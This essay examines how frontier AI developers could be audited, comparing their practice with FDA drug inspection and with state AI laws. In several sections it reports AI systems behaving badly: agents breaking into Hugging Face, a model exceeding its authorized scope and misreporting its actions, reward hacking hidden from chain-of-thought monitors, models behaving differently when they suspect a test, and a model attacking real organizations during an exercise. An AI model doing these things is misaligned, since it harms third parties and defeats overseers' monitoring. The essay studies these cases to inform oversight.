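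The report concerns one risk, that AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the company that built them. METR grouped its findings under means, motive and opportunity. An agent needs all three to do deliberate harm, so strong evidence that it lacks any one of them is reassuring about the whole risk, however bad the other two look. The FDA's one-failure rule combines findings in the opposite way, because a safe drug needs every subsystem to work. An auditor of an AI developer would have to decide which approach fits each risk before combining the findings.

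Three researchers also investigated how OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, in a review that METR published in August. They spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' message board from roughly 1,300 transcripts. But according to MINT Research, the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behavior arose during training. An FDA investigator who traced a fault to another subsystem could have inspected that subsystem too. Brundage and colleagues had warned in January that a narrow scope can leave critical risks unexamined.

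### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Much of the criticism of AI audits since January has concerned the auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select. It proposes a clearinghouse to handle accreditation and funding. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, though her firm sells accredited AI assessments and could gain from stricter accreditation.

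Brundage and colleagues share most of these worries. They say a lead auditor should own no shares in the company under audit, and that at AAL-3 someone other than that company must pay for the audit. For lower levels they recommend only research on alternative ways of paying, with progress by the end of 2026. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts free use of models from several of them, including Google DeepMind. When someone asked on X whether Google DeepMind had paid for the August pilot, Brundage replied that AVERI "didn't take any compensation for this work". For the long term he suggested pooling money from the industry, or letting companies pay for their auditors but not select them.

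Letting companies pay for audits but not choose their auditors would remove much of the pressure on auditors to please them. This wouldn't help if only a handful of organizations were qualified, because each would still need to stay on good terms with every developer to get access.

BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* argues that the field already has a framework but lacks the right content for it. BABL AI audits AI systems for a living, so it has a stake too. But the complaint applies to the four assurance levels, which describe in detail how thoroughly an auditor should investigate and give much less detail about what a sound company looks like.

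Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who used to lead responsible-AI work at Meta, wants audits that can change how companies behave. Outside testing alone won't make frontier models safe, she says in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Under the January proposal, an auditor recommends repairs, the board and senior executives receive the full report, and the company may fix problems before anyone publishes the results. This gives a willing company a good chance to improve, but if a company is unwilling, the auditor has to rely on customers, insurers or a government to act on the findings. A drug maker that fails an inspection, by contrast, faces an agency that can stop its products at the border.

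## Who can stop a release inside an AI developer

A drug maker's quality unit can block the release of a batch. AI developers also employ testers, who sometimes object to a product before its release. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that some of its testers had doubts about. In September 2026, it held back a new model that had done badly in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

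### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27. The next day it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

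A few days later OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which covers the decision to launch as well as the fault. For each update, staff test many small changes to the training separately, then combine them into one model and test that. Reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards good answers, uses several reward signals to score what the model writes. These reflect qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and staff decide how much weight each signal gets.

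The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of a user. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user describes a bad business plan. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal carries 80% of the weight, the frank reply scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.58. If it carries half, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60. The flattering reply comes out ahead whenever the main signal's share is below 62.5%. Three changes that each cut that share by seven percentage points would all look harmless alone, but together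 they would lower it from 80% to 59%, enough for the flattering reply to score higher.

Staff then tested the combined model. The offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like it. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and made-up facts, but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a release. It had no pre-release test for flattery, although its published rules for model behavior discourage flattery and some of its researchers were studying related problems.

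In the last and least formal check, experienced staff talked to the model, and some reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged flattery. OpenAI had to choose between good metrics and these impressions, and it launched the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The favorable test results were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI had just added thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to the model's training, and it judges A/B tests partly by the same kind of feedback, so the tests partly measured how well the model had learned to please users. The testers' impressions were the only evidence that didn't depend on user approval or on a test written in advance.

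It is hard to say how unreasonable the decision was at the time, because OpenAI does not report how often testers had raised similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. If testers had doubts about every model, the company could not have blocked every launch, but it could have delayed this one for a few days to find out what felt off. A drug maker's quality unit must ensure that staff investigate an unexplained result before it releases the batch. An inspector who applied that standard to OpenAI would probably object more to the missing investigation than to the launch.

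### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability, made-up facts and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It began adding tests for flattery to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some models early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be minor.

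These are sensible repairs, but most of them concern which evidence counts. The post-mortem attributes the launch decision to "we" and does not name anyone who could have stopped it or who could stop a future launch. Managers could keep the promise to value hands-on testing more and still overrule the testers every time. An auditor could check whether anything had changed by asking for every update since May 2025 that a tester objected to, and what happened to each.

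OpenAI did have a more formal process, its Preparedness Framework, under which a Safety Advisory Group reviews new frontier models. It had published the current version nine days before the rollout. But OpenAI wrote the framework for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it covers incremental updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability. The update that made GPT-4o more flattering almost certainly did not qualify. In its post-mortem, OpenAI acknowledged that its reviews of ordinary behavior had been "less robust and formalized" than its reviews of the risks it formally tracks.

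### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had been due in October in ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding product, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards.

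*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One measured whether it stayed within the scope that users had authorized, and the other whether it accurately reported its own actions. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that it went beyond its original task without checking back for further directions. These faults are worse together. A user can restore files that an AI agent wrongly deleted if the agent reports the deletion, but otherwise the user may not find out for weeks, or ever.

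The stakes were also much higher than they had been with GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, had rated the earlier Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, making it the company's first model to reach that level. The rating meant that the model, with the right tools, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

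With this decision, OpenAI treated the model's behavior as a reason to block a launch, which fits the promise it made after the GPT-4o update. But the promise may not have made the difference, because OpenAI had just watched its agents break into Hugging Face, which gave it other reasons to be careful.

Jain's explanation also doesn't make clear whether OpenAI has a fixed minimum score for alignment or requires each model to do at least as well as the last. Models can get steadily worse under a fixed minimum before one fails, while a comparison can let a bad model pass because its predecessor was bad too. An auditor would want to know which standard OpenAI applied, and whether staff had written it down before they saw the results.

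Jain gave the explanation but may not have made the decision. Under the April 2025 framework, that decision belonged to the chief executive or someone the chief executive had designated. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August but still applied it on September 1. An auditor should ask whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended holding the model back, whether anyone senior argued for releasing it, and whether staff went on using GPT-6.1 inside the company. Jain told reporters that development should be safe "no matter whether that's in the company" or when OpenAI ships a model to users.

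Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI a fair amount of credit but objects that a private company should not be making a decision like this. Practice in the drug industry partly supports that objection. A drug maker decides whether to release a batch, but the FDA decides whether a new drug may be sold. GPT-6.1 was closer to a new drug than to a new batch, so even an excellent quality unit inside OpenAI would have been doing a job that, for drugs, belongs mostly to the government.

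The episode is good evidence that OpenAI can stop a release even at some commercial cost. It is weaker evidence about how the company handles close calls, because a model that narrowly passes is released like any other, and the close call doesn't make the news.

### Who has the last word

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI sets out the steps for a model with potentially dangerous abilities:

1. Staff test the model and send the Safety Advisory Group a report on its capabilities. If the model crosses a threshold, they also report on the safeguards.
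2. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones.
3. The chief executive, or a designated person, decides whether to release the model and whether to accept any remaining risk.
4. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The Safety Advisory Group is the closest thing OpenAI has to a drug maker's quality unit, but it can only make recommendations, whereas a quality unit makes decisions. OpenAI states that its leaders can also decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The same leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and choose its chair. This is a less important difference, because a drug maker's managers also hire the people in its quality unit.

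The board can overrule the chief executive, but most of what it knows may come from the chief executive. Under the framework, the board's committee has "visibility into processes" and can require reports from OpenAI's leaders. Employees can request a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendations, except for very sensitive information, and can raise concerns about violations. These provisions would help an auditor, because a tester whose advice the company ignored can find out what the group recommended.

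A late reversal by the board may also do little good. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update within a day because it runs ChatGPT on its own servers. But a company that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

OpenAI's leaders can also relax the standard if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The company must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. This has some logic, since one company's caution achieves less when the same danger is available elsewhere. But a drug maker's quality unit can't accept more impurities just because a competitor's tablets contain more.

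OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's newer document for regulators, adds little about the release decision. It refers readers back to the same appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI governs deployment. It does commit the company to withholding a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, and it gives the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversight of systemic risk for EU purposes. OpenAI's lawyers oversee changes to the document, and both that board and the Safety and Security Committee see the important changes.

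According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, other developers also promise internal and external oversight. The policies that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had in force in 2025 also kept the release decision inside the company. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave it jointly to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to share their decision before going ahead with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a corporate governance body had to accept the argument for a model's safety before general release if the model had reached a critical capability level.

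Anthropic and OpenAI revise these policies often, so the details may have changed. On paper, Anthropic's arrangement gave a safety official more power than OpenAI's gives its advisory group, because the official shared the decision. How much more depends on what happens when the official and the chief executive disagree. At Google DeepMind, the strength of the safety check depends on who sits on the governance body and whether any of them are also responsible for the launch date.

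### A proposal for internal audit

A company could also have a team that checks how such decisions get made. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose that AI developers adopt internal audit, which is standard in banks and listed companies. Internal auditors examine whether a company's governance, risk management and controls work. Their head, the Chief Audit Executive, reports to the board, and they are separate from the staff who build products or work on safety. At OpenAI, such a team would give the board a source of information that doesn't pass through the chief executive.

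Each year the Chief Audit Executive would assess the company's risks and propose an audit plan for the board to approve. The plan would put the riskiest areas first, even if others were next in the rotation. Gomez and colleagues divide the audit work into three levels.

| Level | What auditors would check | How fast findings go stale | Cost and disruption | What this level misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
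| Model | Whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect real behavior; whether filters block harmful answers | Fast | High; can hold up a release | Theft of the model's weights |
| System | Access controls, logging, monitoring, incident response | Moderately fast | Medium | How often attacks on the model succeed |
| Governance | Who approves releases, how concerns reach the board, who can override a safety decision | Slowly | Low | Whether the technical safeguards work |

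A governance audit in early 2025 could have shown OpenAI's board that tests of ordinary behavior did not block launches and that the company had no settled way of handling testers' doubts. This would have been easy to discover, but auditing governance alone is not enough. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit agency that had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but left known security flaws unpatched, and attackers exploited them.

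Auditors could not have caught the flattery itself in time. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout started, whereas even a rapid, unscheduled audit takes six to eight weeks. Annual audits are the professional norm for high-risk areas, but major AI models come out about every 110 days, so a developer might release three between audits. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest yearly audits for governance, more frequent ones for fast-changing risks or after serious incidents, and automated monitoring for technical systems. Auditing everything more often would take staff away from safety work. Automated monitoring also needs to be checked, as does the work of whoever checks it.

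Auditors' conclusions also depend on the evidence they can see. Gomez and colleagues sort this evidence into four types, and the GPT-4o case shows why each matters. An auditor could learn who was responsible for the launch from structural documents, such as organization charts and board minutes. Written procedures would list the required tests. Only operational evidence, such as interviews and internal messages, would reveal that testers had felt uneasy and what managers did about it. With technical access, the auditor could compare the model's answers before and after the update. Restricting the last two types protects secrets, but the auditor must then judge the process mainly from descriptions of it.

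The company must also choose who does the auditing. Its own employees know the systems and can see sensitive material without it leaving the company, but outsiders may not believe them. Employees from the safety teams may end up auditing controls they helped design, unless the company makes them wait first. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it knows less about the company, needs access to its secrets, and may want to sell it consulting. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture in which a permanent Chief Audit Executive brings in outside specialists. The company can change the mixture later. Monzo, a British bank, began with a fully outsourced team in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

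The mixture seems right for a company with valuable secrets and few qualified auditors to choose from. But internal auditors mainly tell the board whether the release process works. They don't decide which models to release, although an audit of a model can delay its release. A developer could adopt the whole proposal and still have nobody with the authority of a drug maker's quality unit.

### The company's incentives

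One objection to relying on insiders to stop a release is that they share the company's interests. An AI developer's auditors and safety staff depend on it for their salaries and may own shares in it. They may also sincerely believe that a delay would let a less careful rival take the market. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may see in-house auditing as "marking one's own homework". Having auditors report to the board helps only if the directors want to hear bad news.

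Drug law allows this conflict of interest in the quality unit but adds outside inspection. An employee who wants to reject a batch can therefore point out that inspectors will read the file. Even managers who care only about money must take that argument seriously, because a failed quality unit can put the whole firm out of control.

The arrangement doesn't always work. Staff at Intas were still destroying records three years after an inspection had found similar faults. But inspectors did eventually discover this, which they could never have done from the quality unit's reports alone.

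AI developers have begun to add outside checks. In November 2026, for example, four organizations started evaluating alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside OpenAI, according to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. None of the four is a government agency, so they have to rely on agreements with OpenAI, whereas an FDA inspector could rely on the law. The law also defines what a drug maker's quality unit must be able to do, and inspectors can compare this with what happened. AI developers have no legally defined quality unit to inspect, so a manager who overrules the safety staff may be following company policy.

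Outside inspection could also make internal objections harder to find. If every overruled objection counts against the company, managers have a reason to discourage staff from writing objections down. Device makers may similarly put less in their internal audits now that the FDA can read them. An inspector who finds no objections in two years of release records should talk to the testers.

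## When a training fault damages the safety tests

Even testers with the power to stop a release can act only on what their tests reveal. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training mistake at Google that damaged the evidence developers use to monitor their models and made one kind of bad behavior harder to see.

### How the penalty reached the reasoning

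Before answering a hard question, a current AI model usually writes out its reasoning in a separate text called a chain of thought. This may contain a plan, a failed attempt and the model's reasons for trying something else. Developers want to read it because an AI agent can take hundreds of actions on one task, and the actions alone don't always reveal what it is trying to do.

No person could read all of this text, so a second AI model usually does. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, says that one agent typically reviews another's actions and reasoning so that the developer can stop the reviewed agent before it does harm. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's "monitorability" as how well people can tell from such evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

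Developers want monitors to catch shortcuts, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose a developer asks a model for a program that sorts names, and checks the program on ten examples. The model could get full marks by submitting a program that only stores the ten answers and can't sort anything. Models often write about such a plan before carrying it out, which makes the shortcut easy to catch.

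Google's reinforcement learning included a penalty for shortcuts, which the company accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), compares the affected run with a similar one "after thought visibility was removed". The grader, which scores the model's attempts, could therefore probably see the reasoning when it assigned penalties. A model can then raise its score either by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it in its reasoning.

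### What an auditor would have seen

Google measured the effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. By the end of the run, words associated with shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions were 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention had risen from 11.2% to 36.4%.

An auditor who saw only the monitoring results would probably have concluded that the penalty was working. The training records would show that staff had penalized shortcuts, and the monitoring records would show 61% less talk of them. An auditor with a checklist could have passed both sets of records, and might even have been reassured that they agreed.

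Google published only percentages, so the counts in this table are invented. They are based on the assumptions that the model took 100 shortcuts in a batch of tasks at the start, and that shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the telltale features.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

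A monitor that caught every shortcut the model mentioned would have found 80 instead of 89, a fall of about 10%. The 61% figure is larger because it counts words, and the model may mention a shortcut once or many times. By either measure, the auditor would have seen an apparent improvement while the total number of shortcuts rose and the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

An auditor who corrected for the monitor's misses using an outdated catch rate would still undercount the shortcuts. If an earlier check had found that the monitor catches 89% of them, the auditor would divide 80 by 0.89 and estimate about 90 in total. That is 36 too few, because the catch rate had since dropped to about 64%.

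Google avoided this mistake because it also examined the solutions. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in its comparison run, which gives some evidence about the cause. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. But this was one small run, and the effect could be larger or smaller when training a full-sized model. An auditor would want to know whether the same fault had occurred in any production run, and how Google had checked.

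FDA investigators may widen an inspection when a check gives a bad result. Here the training fault made the monitoring results look better, so an auditor who waited for a bad result would have had no reason to look at training.

### Models that suspect a test

Safety tests can also mislead an auditor if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. A model completes a huge number of graded exercises during training, so it may well learn to recognize one. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December study. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents write much less reasoning when told about a monitor.

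Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behavior harder to predict.

The 96% figure does not show that the model behaved any differently. The model may mention a possible test just as often when it works for real customers, in which case the test results could still be representative. An auditor could compare the runs in which the model mentioned a possible test with the runs in which it didn't, but a test with 500 runs would have only 20 of the latter. If the model had a 10% chance of misbehaving in each such run, there would still be a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that it misbehaved in none of them. The model may also have suspected a test in some of the 20 without writing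 it down.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment with Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In an environment built to tempt models into a shortcut, Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs. When the instructions began with a line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with rates of 57% and 53%.

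An auditor who ran only the version with the extra line would conclude that the new model took 87% fewer shortcuts than the old one. Without that line, the reduction was only 40%. These figures come from a single environment, and peralice calls the work tentative. The version without the line was also artificial, so 34% isn't an estimate of behavior in ordinary use.

An incident at AISI in July 2026 suggests that models don't always behave better when they suspect a test, and therefore that auditors can't treat every test result as a lower limit on the real problem. The institute had given an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

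In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the exercise. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that the model's stated belief explains its actions.

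Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The models could have improved because they were trained better or because they recognized that they were being evaluated. An auditor would need to know which, because an improvement that depends on recognizing a test may not carry over to customers' use.

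Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5's awareness of evaluations had "only modest behavioral effects" so far. But in its August *Risk Report* (2026), the company lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal workings as well as its text. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavioral audit, compared with 32 to 36% for three other models. This figure and AISI's 96% measure different things, since a model can consider the possibility of a test and then ignore it. The post objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much the awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. This is a serious gap, because an auditor needs to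 know both to correct a result.

### Where the comparison with a drug laboratory fails

A miscalibrated instrument can cause a similar problem in a drug laboratory. If the instrument reads 5% too high, a tablet with 92% of its labeled dose appears to have 96.6% and passes a 95% minimum, even though the analyst has followed the method and the paperwork is in order. An inspector who discovers the fault has reason to doubt every result from that instrument since its last good calibration, including the results for good tablets.

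So far this is much like Google's case, in which a fault outside the monitoring made its results misleading without making them look suspicious. But the laboratory can fix this by measuring a reference sample of known strength, finding the size of the error, and correcting or repeating its earlier measurements.

The remedy works for drugs because a tablet contains the same dose whether a chemist dissolves it in a flask or a patient swallows it. An AI model may behave differently in a test than in use. If it does, repeating the test many times does not correct the error, though it makes the result more precise.

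A reference sample is also harder to make. Auditors can place a model in an environment with an obvious temptation and see whether the monitor catches the model giving in, but the model may recognize the environment as a test. Fable 5.2 almost never took shortcuts in most of the environments that peralice's group had built to tempt models, but it did on an ordinary coding task that happened to have exploitable flaws.

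Recalibration also would not have helped in Google's case. A monitor could read the model's text as accurately at the end of training as at the start and still miss more shortcuts, because the model no longer wrote about them. Similarly, a production fault could change tablets so that a laboratory's usual method no longer detected an impurity. Someone in production would have to tell the laboratory that it needed another method.

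People in drug factories react to inspections, as when staff at Intas tore up records after hearing that investigators were coming. But the investigators could examine the culture plates directly, and the colonies on them were the same no matter who was watching. An auditor who distrusts an AI developer's staff and tests the model directly may still get a result that depends on the model's awareness of the audit.

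### What auditors can check

Before relying on monitoring results, an auditor should ask how the developer trained the model, and especially what the grader could see. If the grader could see the model's reasoning, the auditor should find out what the grader rewarded or penalized, and compare the model's reasoning before and after that stage of training. METR's review of the Hugging Face break-in could not cover these questions because training was outside its scope.

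*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, December 2026), by a team from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. An auditor could use a similar method to investigate whether a fall in reported shortcuts came from better behavior, though the developer would have to provide detailed training records.

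Even without a training fault, auditors should not assume that a model's written reasoning is complete. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could manage only problems that would take about six, according to 凤凰网科技. Google and OpenAI have both reported that their newest models are harder to monitor than earlier ones. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes from AISI's tests that many properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

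AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehavior that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. An auditor can also check the reasoning against the finished work, as Google did. In the sorting example, this would mean running the program on names outside the ten examples. A program that had only stored the answers would fail, whatever the model wrote in its reasoning.

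More realistic tests may make models less likely to suspect they are being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that four older models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did little better than chance at telling simulated research tasks at an AI developer from real use. Newer models may do better, so auditors would have to repeat this check for every model they test.

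Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. This seems right, because the model may wrongly reach the same conclusion outside a test, where the people are real. A good result deserves less weight when the model suspected a test, and less still if nobody has checked what its training taught it to leave out.

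## The audits AI developers face now

An auditor needs the developer's training records to find out what a grader could see during training. Starting in 2028, an Illinois law will give auditors access to the materials they need for a yearly audit of each large developer. Until then, outsiders mostly depend on agreements like those Anthropic and OpenAI made in autumn 2026, for which each company chose its own assessors.

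### Illinois from 2028

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. From January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's section on safety frameworks. A company that becomes a large developer after that date has 90 days before this duty begins, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

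Under that section, a developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. According to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the framework must address risk assessment, mitigations, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the risks of using models inside the company. It must also explain how the developer secures unreleased model weights and makes sure that staff carry out the framework. To check this, an auditor would have to talk to the testers, the security staff and the managers who approve releases. The audit therefore covers most of the company, but only its handling of catastrophic risks.

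The auditor's report must describe whether the developer complies and recommend improvements. The law, as quoted in DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), also requires a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, "including its designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for the framework. "Empowerment" could be the most useful word in the act, because an auditor can't properly assess a safety official's power without finding out what happened the last time that official objected to a release. On Connecticut's drug inspection form, by contrast, a quality unit can get a "Yes" even if it has never rejected a batch. But the act doesn't define "internal controls", so a lenient auditor might accept an organization chart as sufficient evidence.

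DLA Piper's list of what an audit report must contain does not include an overall verdict. A developer with one weak filter could therefore receive a report with a single adverse finding, and so could a developer whose managers ignore the safety chief.

The Illinois act sets detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology distributor. But the developer hires the auditor, so a firm that wants to be rehired the next year has a reason to be lenient.

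Developers may also redact the report where they think it necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They publish the redacted version with a summary and send it to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. DLA Piper found no provision that explicitly entitles any state body to see the full report. The attorney general, who alone can enforce the act, may therefore learn of a failure only from the redacted version. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and five years afterward, so a court could presumably order it to produce a copy.

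Illinois also requires an anonymous channel for employees who want to report problems. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that the developer must update these employees monthly and give officers and directors a quarterly summary. Under these rules, a report like the one a senior manager at Intas sat on for six days should reach the board within about three months. But the yearly audit covers only compliance with the section on frameworks, so auditors may not have to check whether the channel works.

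### California, New York and the European code

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Both are very similar to the Illinois law, according to DLA Piper, except that neither requires an independent audit. Both laws require developers to publish a framework, comply with it and report critical safety incidents. If a developer quietly breaks its framework, California will probably find out only from an incident report, a journalist or a whistleblower. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, so the state will depend even more on what developers choose to disclose.

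These laws also leave out much of what can go wrong at an AI developer. Under California's law, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users would almost certainly fall outside that definition.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company can sign it to help show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Under the Safety and Security chapter, the company writes its own framework, including its criteria for acceptable risk. At least once a year, the company itself must review whether the framework is adequate and whether staff have followed it. In Illinois, the outside auditor has to assess only whether staff have followed the framework.

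The chapter calls for independent evaluators to help test a model unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed, or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. The company must also make someone responsible for assuring the board that its risk management works, a role much like that of the internal audit team Gomez and colleagues propose. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models itself under the AI Act. European rules therefore cover both the company's organization and its models, but they don't require one outside auditor to examine the two together.

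### Holding developers to their own promises

The Illinois auditor checks whether the framework covers the required topics and whether the developer follows it, but not whether the framework would keep anyone safe. This gives developers a reason to promise little. Suppose one developer promises that outside experts will spend four weeks testing each new model for help with biological weapons, and another promises "appropriate testing". The first breaks its promise if its experts finish even once after three weeks, while the second could comply by asking the model questions for a day.

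FDA investigators draw on detailed regulations and decades of experience to judge whether a drug maker's own procedures are adequate. Auditors of AI developers have much less to guide them. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make standardized safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. She worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" puts "the cart before the horse". The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly criticizes a blueprint for federal rules because its third-party audits would rely on methods that don't exist yet.

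The best argument for auditing developers against their own frameworks is that a legislature writing detailed technical standards in 2026 would probably have got many of them wrong, and would have struggled to correct them as fast as the models changed. A published promise at least gives the auditor something definite to check, and even a modest framework is useful if the company has to follow it when a release is running late. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as part of a shift from making companies document their processes to making them show that the processes work.

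There is also a political argument against requiring stricter audits, which is that such bills may not pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules through June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills failed while laws that mirror industry practice passed.

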